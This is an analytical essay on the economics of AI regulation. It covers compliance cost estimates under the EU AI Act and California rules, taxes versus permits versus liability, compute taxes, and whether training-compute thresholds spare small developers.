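The Commission's official estimate was lower than the study's, at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission left out some categories of cost that the study had included. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, gave the Commission's assessment a negative opinion (*Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements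 for Artificial Intelligence*). Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, criticised the assumed wage of €32 an hour as too low for people who understand both AI and the law. Doubling the wage would add about €11,000 to the study's figure for each system. Renda and colleagues excluded outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms are the most likely to need.

### California's hours and the chatbots' hours

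In 2025, California's privacy regulator finalised rules that make businesses assess the risks of handling sensitive personal data. The rules also give people notice and a chance to opt out when software makes significant decisions about them, such as those on jobs or housing. The state's economists consulted industry and assumed a first risk assessment would take 120 hours, which comes to $6,768 per business at $56.40 an hour. The work on automated decisions would take programmers 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810.

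In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) instead told three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. He did the same for a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

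| Hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

Rinehart concludes that governments systematically underestimate compliance costs. The language models' risk-assessment estimates for later years are consistent with this, at two to eight times the official figures, but some of ChatGPT's first-year estimates are lower than the state's. Agreement between the models' estimates is also weak evidence, because the models were trained on much the same text and none of them has done compliance work. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart 2025) used four models to estimate the cost of AB 1018,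 a broader bill on automated decisions, and their ten-year estimates per firm ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. Multiplying such figures across the state's businesses produced a total in the trillions, which Rinehart says is sure to be too high.

His ten-year totals for the privacy rules need even more caution. The official figures he quotes for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. These add up to $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion over ten years, but he reports $4 billion to $7 billion. His point about wages is sounder. Many small businesses would have to hire consultants, and at the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity specialists, the 120 hours would cost $17,760.

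The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives a final official cost estimate of $4.8 billion over ten years for the whole package of rules, which includes cybersecurity audits. IAPP reports that the estimate fell from $10 billion after the agency changed the rules. The agency expects $282 billion in benefits, nearly all from a forecast drop in cybercrime, so that figure is little evidence that the requirements for automated decisions are worth their cost.

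### What a frontier developer would pay

The best-known estimate for developers of large general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit that was lobbying for strict rules during the final negotiations on the AI Act. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's version, the toughest then under discussion, not the law that passed. The memo assumes five extra staff for at least three months on San Francisco salaries, outside testers at $3,000 a day, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. These items add up to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.34% of the investment in the model, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, or 0.07%.

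The percentages are low partly because the memo counts the full price of the chips toward each model, though a developer can reuse them. But if the true investment were a tenth as large, the compliance cost for a model like GPT-4 would rise only from 0.22% to 2.2% of it. Rinehart, who opposes such rules, reached figures of a similar size in June 2025 by asking language models about New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier developers. They estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or up to $562,000 at $200 an hour.

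All these figures are forecasts. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety practices, took effect in January 2026, but developers appear to have published nothing on what compliance costs them.

The forecasts also leave out delay. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, a one-month delay would cost the developer far more than €1.4 million. Estimates of the savings from deregulation tend to leave out effects that offset those savings. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises up to €5 billion in lower administrative costs by 2029 from loosening EU digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, calls the package's savings estimates simplistic and one-sided because other effects could outweigh them.

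### Why small firms feel it most

Suppose a rule costs every firm $5 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, 5% for one with $100 million, and 50% for one with $10 million, which would be enough to close the smallest company.

Real estimates show a similar pattern. In The Future Society's memo, investment in a model rises 33-fold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but the compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold. The California agency estimates the ongoing cost at $16,377 a year for a small business and $20,431 for a typical one. A quality management system costs more to set up than the average AI product costs to develop, but a company with twenty products can spread the expense and pay €9,650 to €16,500 per product.

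Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a firm can afford. A start-up with $10 million in revenue and $300 million from investors can pay the $5 million, while a university laboratory or a self-funded company may not be able to. Lawmakers can also exempt firms below a certain size, which removes the burden on them but leaves some risk uncovered.

### From the firm to the people behind it

How a company's compliance bill divides among its shareholders, customers and workers depends on whether the cost grows with sales.

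Some compliance costs do, for example when a rule requires a person to review every automated loan decision. In a competitive market, the share of such a cost that customers pay is roughly

customers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where each elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded responds to a 1% change in price. If supply responds three times as strongly as demand, customers pay 75%. Customers who can easily switch to something else pay less.

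A fixed cost, by contrast, falls on shareholders at first. If a chatbot company earns the most profit at $20 a month, a $5 million legal bill does not change that, because raising the price would lose as many customers as before. Over time, firms that can't cover the bill leave the market or never enter it. The remaining firms face less competition and can charge more, so customers end up paying too.

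Official estimates rarely trace compliance costs to the people who ultimately pay them. The California agency's form lists the cost to an individual as "unknown". The agency forecasts that its rules will eliminate 92,000 jobs in 2028 and create 358,000 by 2037, but it does not say whether the people who lose jobs will get the new ones.

Taxpayers and patients can also pay. The University of California's health system estimated that AB 1018 would cost it $42 million initially and about $24 million a year after that.

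People also lose out when compliance costs keep a product from reaching them. Rinehart gives the hypothetical case of a community bank that uses automated credit scoring to lend to people whom other banks neglect. If the bank drops the software to avoid $3 million in compliance costs, some of those people won't get loans. Compliance budgets don't include that loss, and most of the people affected will never know that a rule was involved.

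### What happened under European privacy law

The best measurements of such effects come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It covers companies of every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after GDPR enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with vendors owned by Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

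The websites chose which vendors to drop, so the result is weak evidence about whether small vendors could afford to comply. It is better evidence of buyers avoiding risk. A hospital unsure what an AI law requires might similarly prefer Microsoft to a start-up, even if the start-up complies fully.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Using a model of the market's long-run state with and without the law, they estimated that GDPR lowers consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites this as an example of what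 consumers lose when rules keep products off the market.

The study compares the market before and after GDPR, so it can't fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes in the app store. Some of the apps that left may have misused personal data, in which case their exit was part of the law's purpose. The estimate of lost consumer surplus also leaves out the value of better privacy.

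GDPR is a fairly good guide to broad AI rules, such as California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses. It is a poor guide to laws that cover only a handful of frontier developers, because those companies are unlikely to abandon their main product over a million-euro bill, and training costs already shut out most potential rivals.

### Letting AI do the paperwork

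Cost estimates based on today's staff hours may be too high if technology changes how compliance work is done. *Automated Compliance* notes that complying with President Obama's Clean Power Plan cost much less than forecast, largely because renewable energy became cheaper. The paper predicts that AI will similarly lower the cost of complying with AI regulation. AI systems could test other models for dangerous capabilities, watch for security incidents, write legally required reports, and train employees.

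Automation would not remove every cost. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, and some tests need human participants. If a law makes a developer wait six months before distributing a model, automation does not shorten the wait. The duties that are easiest to automate may therefore not be a large developer's main expense. Small firms could gain more, because paperwork and testing take up a larger share of their budgets.

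The paper's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Its example, with placeholder numbers, is a bill that would punish unauthorised exports of models that could substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, cost at most $10,000 per model, and be available to every firm on fair terms.

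A compute threshold is meant to limit compliance costs to firms that can afford them, whereas this trigger would cap the cost of the test for everyone. For the company with $10 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.1%. The promise of a guaranteed market would also encourage companies to build the test.

### Who decides that the machine is ready?

In the sample clause, the Secretary of Commerce makes the finding, so an administration that dislikes the rule could block it by never making one, without repealing anything. An independent scientific body would be safer, particularly if the law gave it a deadline and required it to publish its reasons.

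Any certifier would also struggle to verify the 1% error rate. It would need to try a test on about 300 dangerous models to show with 95% confidence that the test misses no more than 1% of them, even if the test caught every one. That many dangerous models may never exist, and identifying them requires the slow human experiments that the test is meant to replace. If the certifier insisted on this evidence, it might never approve a test, but if it accepted less, it could approve one that misses dangerous models.

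The more basic problem is that a rule could arrive too late, as *Automated Compliance* concedes, if dangerous capabilities appear before the tools that make compliance cheap. How much the delay matters depends on the rule's net benefit in the meantime. Suppose compliance costs $400 million a year by hand and $40 million once AI can do it, three years from now. If the rule prevents $1 billion of harm a year, it is worth adopting today, and waiting forgoes $1.8 billion in net benefits. If it prevents only $200 million a year, waiting is better, because the rule would cost more than it saves until automation arrives. The sample trigger doesn't distinguish these cases, because it depends on the cost of compliance and not on the size of the risk.

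The EU considered a similar mechanism. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, describes a Commission plan to start the AI Act's high-risk duties six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready. Because nobody knew when that would be, the firm advised clients to keep preparing, which reduced the saving from the delay. The final law moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

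A legislature could keep most of a trigger's advantage by using it only for small firms. The largest developers, for whom compliance by hand costs a fraction of a percent of revenue, would have to comply at once. Smaller firms would have to comply when the price of an approved test fell below a set level, or on a fixed date if that came first. The law could also bring that date forward if evaluators found the dangerous capability in any model a small firm could afford to train.

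## Would taxes, tradable permits or liability reduce risk more cheaply than rules?

Safety rules usually require every developer to take the same precautions, even if these cost some developers much more than others. Economists tend to prefer a price on harm, which lets each developer decide how much harm to prevent.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each create ten units of risk, and the government wants to remove ten units in total. The cost of removing another unit starts near zero and rises steadily, by $1 million per unit at Alder and by $4 million per unit at Birch. A rule could require each developer to remove five units. A tax could instead charge $8 million for every unit that remains. Each developer would then remove risk until removing more would cost over $8 million per unit. Or the government could give each developer free permits for five units of risk and let them trade.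 Birch would then buy three permits from Alder at $8 million each.

| | Same rule for both | Tax | Tradable permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder removes | 5 units for $12.5 million | 8 units for $32 million | 8 units for $32 million |
| Birch removes | 5 units for $50 million | 2 units for $8 million | 2 units for $8 million |
| Total cost of precautions | $62.5 million | $40 million | $40 million |
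| Alder's bill, with tax or permits | $12.5 million | $48 million | $8 million |
| Birch's bill, with tax or permits | $50 million | $72 million | $32 million |

The tax and the permits remove the same risk as the rule for $22.5 million less. The tax also takes $80 million from the developers. The government can spend that money, so society doesn't lose it, but both developers would prefer the rule to the tax. Liability works like a tax that developers pay only after harm has happened.

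The saving depends on someone being able to measure a unit of risk, which is feasible for everyday harms such as car crashes but close to impossible for catastrophes.

### Taxes against limits

Even with good measurement, a price, such as a tax, isn't always better than a limit. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) argued that economists' general preference for prices had little support in economic theory. A tax and a limit could produce the same result if the government knew exactly what safety costs and what it is worth. If it has to guess the cost, it can use a tax to set what developers pay for the last unit of safety, without knowing how much safety they will provide, or it can set the amount with a limit and accept an uncertain cost.

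Weitzman's formula for the average gain from using a tax instead of a limit is

advantage of prices = s² (B″ + C″) / (2 C″²)

C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit of safety rises as developers supply more. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each unit prevents less harm than the one before. The variance s² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of what one more unit costs. The tax is better if the result is positive, and the limit is better if it is negative.

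Suppose the government's estimate is typically wrong by $2 million, so s² is 4, and C″ is 2. Under a tax, an error of that size changes the amount of safety by one unit. On average, the tax is better by $0.75 million if B″ is −0.5, but the limit is better by $2 million if B″ is −6.

A strongly negative B″ means that damage rises steeply as safety falls. Falling one unit short then does great harm, while an extra unit adds little benefit, so it is worth paying more to be sure of the amount. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight might attract too few aircraft, so it is better to order the flights, even if that doesn't use the cheapest planes. When damage rises slowly, the exact amount matters less, and a tax keeps firms from spending far more on a precaution than it is worth.

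Uncertainty about the harm does not affect the choice between a tax and a limit, because it makes both worse by the same amount, unless safety tends to be most expensive when it is most valuable. That pattern favours a limit, since a tax would lead developers to cut back on safety when it is most valuable. AI may fit this pattern if more capable models are both more dangerous and harder to make safe.

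The case for a tax is stronger when there are many firms, because unexpected changes in their costs partly cancel out. With five developers whose costs vary independently, the −6 in the example shrinks to −1.2, and the tax comes out ahead by $0.4 million. But frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which removes most of this advantage.

### Does the damage from AI rise steeply?

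Weitzman's result favours a tax on the probability of an epidemic if every equal cut in that probability is worth the same, as the break-even calculations earlier assumed, because B″ is then zero. But nobody can observe that probability, so a real tax would have to fall on something else, such as compute. The danger may also jump at some level of capability, since a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is far more dangerous than one that almost can. Near such a jump, Weitzman's result favours a limit. He derived the formula for small errors about cost, so here it can only indicate which instrument is better, not by how much.

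The usual comparison with pollution also fails. A power station emits sulphur dioxide every day, and a monitor in the chimney can measure it. An AI catastrophe might not happen for decades, so there is no harm to measure beforehand, and the damage might exceed everything the developer owns. Weitzman noted that prices start at a disadvantage where measuring harm continuously is hard but a pass-or-fail check is easy. His example was open-pit mines, where inspectors can easily check the anti-pollution equipment but can hardly measure what seeps into the ground. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are more like the equipment check. They can give evidence that a model has passed a capability threshold, but they don't measure how much releasing it would add to the risk of an epidemic.

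### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Developers may honestly believe that their products are safer than the government thinks. The preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows how this undermines a tax.

Suppose a developer expects $100 million in sales from a new product. The government expects the product to do $150 million of harm to other people, but the developer expects only $60 million. If the government taxes the actual harm afterwards, the developer expects a $60 million bill and releases the product. If the developer and the government had agreed on the risk, the same tax would have led to the right decision.

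The government could instead charge its own estimate of $150 million in advance. That would stop this release, but the developer also has to decide how widely to test the product first. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a bigger test is more likely to reveal whether the product is harmful but exposes more people to it. Where the expected harm is too high for immediate release, the best number of testers is

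testers = k × (a × R × N / k)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of k, the number that guarantees an informative result. N is the population, and *a*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the chance of an informative result grows with the size of the test. R is the expected later gain per user from having the information, divided by the expected net harm per tester.

With a population of 100 million, k at 1 million, *a* at 0.5 and R at 0.004, the best test has 40,000 users. An optimistic developer expects good news from the test. If this leads it to think the later gain is 2.5 times as large, it chooses 250,000 users, even when it pays a tax on each user equal to the government's estimate of the harm. The tax could correct for this only if the government knew what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. A single tax rate for all developers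 would be right only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage scheme. The regulator first uses its own estimate of the harm to decide whether to allow immediate release or require a test with a limited number of users. After the test, it allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and would want to test on at least as many people as the limit allows.

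The scheme is "optimal" according to the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer's optimism is correct, it delays or blocks a good product. It also relies on a small test revealing the harm. If one user in ten million would use the product to attack a city, a test with 40,000 ordinary users has a 0.4% chance of including such a person. Experts who look for dangerous uses would be more likely to find them, but the model covers only ordinary users.

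The scheme also works only if the developer can withdraw the product. If release is irreversible from the start, the best policy in the model is to allow products whose benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid the rest. This case includes open-weight models, though a developer could test one on its own servers before releasing it.

Guerreiro and colleagues would favour a price over rules where developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay. They note that Joshua Gans found an up-front tax to be fully efficient in a model without disagreement about the risk.

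### Taxing compute

A tax would probably fall on compute, since nobody can measure the risk directly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when the price of compute changes. In the model, developers race to build the best system and divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. They face a "safety tax", researchers' term for the extra cost of making a system safe, not a tax imposed by government.

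More expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if

θ > α / β

where α measures how strongly safety improves with compute spent on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax leads every developer to halve its compute for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 0.5, they fall by 16%, because the developer loses more from doing less safety work than it gains from having a weaker model.

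A compute tax could therefore increase the risk, and there is little evidence on θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which harmlessness and helpfulness improved at similar rates as language models grew. This suggests that cheaper compute might make AI safer, but the models in that study are far weaker than today's. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many settings but did not prove them.

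Exempting safety research from the tax would help in principle. But Gan points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can itself advance capability. Companies would have an incentive to label capability research as safety research. A tax could still be useful for raising money, and Gan notes that Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

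A flat compute tax falls on academics as well as companies. If the rate were 20%, a university laboratory that spends $1 million a year on compute would owe $200,000, though its models may pose no catastrophic risk. A company could pass part of the tax on to its customers, but a laboratory on a fixed grant would have to do less research. The government could avoid this by exempting small amounts of compute.

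Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising one developer's compute. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make matters worse by driving rivals to neglect safety. The large subsidy conflicts with plurality because it gives one company control of the technology. It also fails to guarantee safety if the developer values a more powerful model in itself, and not only as a way to win the race.

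### Permits and auctions

Tradable permits fix the total amount of compute in advance, which is an advantage if damage rises steeply as compute grows. In "Plan A", a 2026 proposal by Larsen and colleagues, countries would cap their total production of compute and robots, auction permits, and pay the revenue to the public as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that this is equivalent to a tax on capital, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build anything. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap only the compute that companies use to serve consumers, on the grounds that a cap on all AI compute would be too harsh on research. That may save energy, but it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

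Permit trading treats a unit of compute as equally dangerous wherever it is used. Suppose a government caps training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP and gives ten developers permits for 10²⁶ each. If one developer buys all the permits, it can train a single model with ten times as much compute, which may be what the cap was meant to prevent. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the things they regulate are not perfect substitutes. A limit on the compute used to train each model would prevent this but give up some of the savings from trade.

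Permits also go to whoever can pay the most. A company that expects $3 billion in profit from a model can outbid any university, even if the university's research would be worth more to the public. Giving permits away according to past use would be no fairer, because established companies would receive a valuable asset and newcomers would have to buy permits from them. The government could reserve some permits for researchers and limit how many one company may hold. A dividend would share the permit revenue with the public, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that a narrow group would still own the machines.

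*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which developers compete on safety. Each developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model safer, which it can't recover. The regulator rejects models below a minimum standard and pairs the rest at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair earns a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The bonus gives developers a reason to spend more than it takes to pass, which a minimum standard alone does not. In the paper's experiments, the auction raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler schemes.

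The regulator would have to score safety on a single scale, and the scheme assumes that more spending always raises the score. This is reasonable for measures such as how often a chatbot gives toxic answers, but much less so for catastrophic risk, where a developer might win the bonus by improving its test score without making the model safer. Bonuses also tend to go to the developers with the most to spend.

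### Liability and insurance

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, even if the developer took reasonable care. It works best for harms that are frequent and easy to trace. California, for instance, requires companies that test self-driving cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages, and insurers have long priced the risk of car crashes.

Liability is a much weaker incentive to reduce risk when the harm could exceed the developer's assets. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the owners' expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $2.5 billion to society but $100 million to the owners.

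Compulsory insurance turns this uncertain future bill into a premium that the developer pays now. The insurer bases the premium on its own view of the risk, which also corrects for a developer's optimism, and it has a financial reason to inspect the developer's precautions. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that when developers can't pay in full, compulsory insurance, up-front taxes and testing with regulatory approval all come closer to the efficient outcome than liability alone. If their model caps the tax at sales revenue, only the two-stage scheme remains fully efficient.

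But insurers can go bankrupt too, and few if any could pay $500 billion. They also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. US law on nuclear power offers a partial model. Each plant must carry about $500 million of insurance, and all reactor operators share further damages up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A pool of that size would cover about 3% of the $500 billion in damage in the example. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no courts in which to sue.

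Compulsory insurance would favour rich companies, because a start-up with few assets may find no insurer willing to cover it. This is partly justified, as the start-up couldn't compensate its victims itself. But if insurers refuse cover only because they don't understand the risk, the requirement harms plurality without good reason.

Strict liability could also deter open release. Suppose an open-weight model would bring its users $300 million of benefits and cause $50 million of expected harm, but earn its developer only $10 million. Releasing it would be worth $250 million to society, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose $40 million and would keep the model private. The taxes in Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model avoid this problem because the developer can charge users the full value of its product, which is impossible for a developer that gives its model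 away. Exempting open models from liability would remove the deterrent, but the people they harm would go uncompensated unless someone else paid.

When the victims are business customers, making the developer liable may change little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms. Those firms bear the cost of ordinary accidents, such as bad legal advice, and the supplier may spend too little on safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefit. Making the supplier liable leads to similar results, probably because the parties renegotiate the supplier's fee. A minimum safety standard raises safety spending, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

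### What legislatures have adopted

By early December 2026, no legislature appears to have enacted a compute tax, tradable compute permits or compulsory insurance against catastrophic AI risk. Legislatures have gone furthest on liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product can still be liable. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but dropped it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

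The United States relies mainly on existing liability and consumer-protection law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make it easier for people to sue over harm the systems cause. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its requirements, but the fines do not rise with the harm, so they don't work as a price on risk.

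There are few price-based laws partly because legislators would have to decide what to charge for, and compute is a poor measure of danger. Developers also have good reason to resist a tax. In the example of Alder and Birch, the tax cost them a combined $120 million, while the less efficient rule cost them $62.5 million. Free permits would cost them less than either, but would be hard to defend to the public because they would be a gift to large companies. A country that acts alone also risks driving data centres abroad, which is why Plan A depends on an international agreement.

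Weitzman also warned that an agency setting a price may be more likely to give in to special interests than a legislature setting limits, although the agency can adjust its price more easily as knowledge improves. This danger is serious for a compute tax because there are only a few frontier developers, and each would save millions from a slightly lower rate.

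## Do training-compute thresholds spare small developers?

Several legislatures use compute to decide which developers must obey their AI safety rules, though none has taxed it. When governments drew up the first compute thresholds in 2023, only rich companies could train a model large enough to cross one, so a single threshold seemed to cover the most powerful models and exempt small developers.

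### Why regulators count operations

The training compute of a language model is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the tokens are the word fragments in the model's training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10²⁵ would therefore occupy a thousand such chips for a year.

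Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available way to identify models that may need oversight. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. The calculation is cheap, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the threshold also usually ends up with a weaker model.

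Training runs that use more compute also cost more, which should protect small developers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million. Those figures exclude salaries and failed experiments, and they may be too low even for compute alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on a run of roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024, which implies about $17 million for 10²⁵.

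Heim and Koessler argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model's risks, and that the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

This limit on the threshold's role makes economic sense. Suppose examining a model costs $1.5 million and, if the model is dangerous, prevents $500 million of expected harm. Examining every model above the threshold is worth the cost if more than 0.3% of them are dangerous. If crossing the threshold instead meant a delay that cost the developer $50 million, more than 10% would have to be dangerous to justify the delay. A crude measure is therefore good enough to trigger a cheap duty but not an expensive one.

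### Who is covered

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is safe enough to be exempt from these duties.

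California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must all publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to use the same two thresholds. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. Few start-ups train models above 10²⁶ operations, and those that do are exempt only from the heavier duties.

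The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June has a lower compute figure and a stricter test of size. A developer must meet "both" of two criteria. It must develop models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and it must have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual budget for AI research and development above $1 billion. In symbols, the rules apply if

compute > 10²⁵ AND (AI revenue > $500 million OR AI research spending > $1 billion)

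The $500 million rises with inflation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter summary of the proposal, has the same structure. Five hypothetical developers show how much the "and" matters. All five earn their revenue entirely from AI and offer their models in Europe.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory: 10²⁴ operations, no revenue, $5 million a year on research | Below the threshold | Not covered | Not covered |
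| Start-up: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $40 million in revenue, $150 million on research | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software company: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion in revenue, $600 million on research | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product yet: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $1.5 billion on research | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties | Covered |
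| Frontier developer: 10²⁷ operations, $20 billion in revenue, $10 billion on research | Systemic-risk duties | All duties | Covered |

The start-up is exempt from Anthropic's rules only because a developer must meet both the compute test and the money test. There is more than one way to meet the money test, so a laboratory with no product can still meet it. Such a laboratory could build a very dangerous model before it sells anything. Under California's revenue test, it would have only the lighter duties.

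Many small companies adapt someone else's large model instead of training their own, and both laws mostly spare them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the original developer's role only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's law covers a company only if the company itself uses, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's framework doesn't address companies that adapt models, so a law based on it would need a similar clause to spare them.

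### Is 10²⁵ too low?

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used to train leading models. According to EconoTimes, he argued that rules meant for the most advanced systems would therefore also cover smaller firms and independent developers. 24/7 Wall St. reported that he had written in October that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies.

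Sacks is right about the gap. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so 10²⁵ was then close to the frontier. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the frontier would grow 64-fold in three years, to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

The June framework's money test exempts small firms even if they train large models, so the conclusion about small firms does not follow. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under the framework until it earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on research. If the duties cost $5 million a year, that would be at most 1% of revenue for any company covered by the revenue test. Sacks's objection is stronger against the EU AI Act, which has no money test for these duties.

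Sacks's word "eventually" has some merit. As training gets cheaper, banks, retailers and software companies may train models above 10²⁵ FLOP for their own use, and some already have large revenues. Whether the rules cover them would depend on what counts as "AI-derived" revenue, which the framework does not define. An online shop that uses AI to recommend products could count all of its sales as AI-derived, or none. But the companies that a broad definition might bring in are large and established, not the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect.

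It is less certain that the money test is still in Anthropic's proposal. CNA reports that a spokesperson said the October draft represents the June framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a "translation of those ideas into legislative language". He also said that it left out some of what the company would like to see passed, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. None of the four criticisms Cimino then answered concerned the size of the companies covered.

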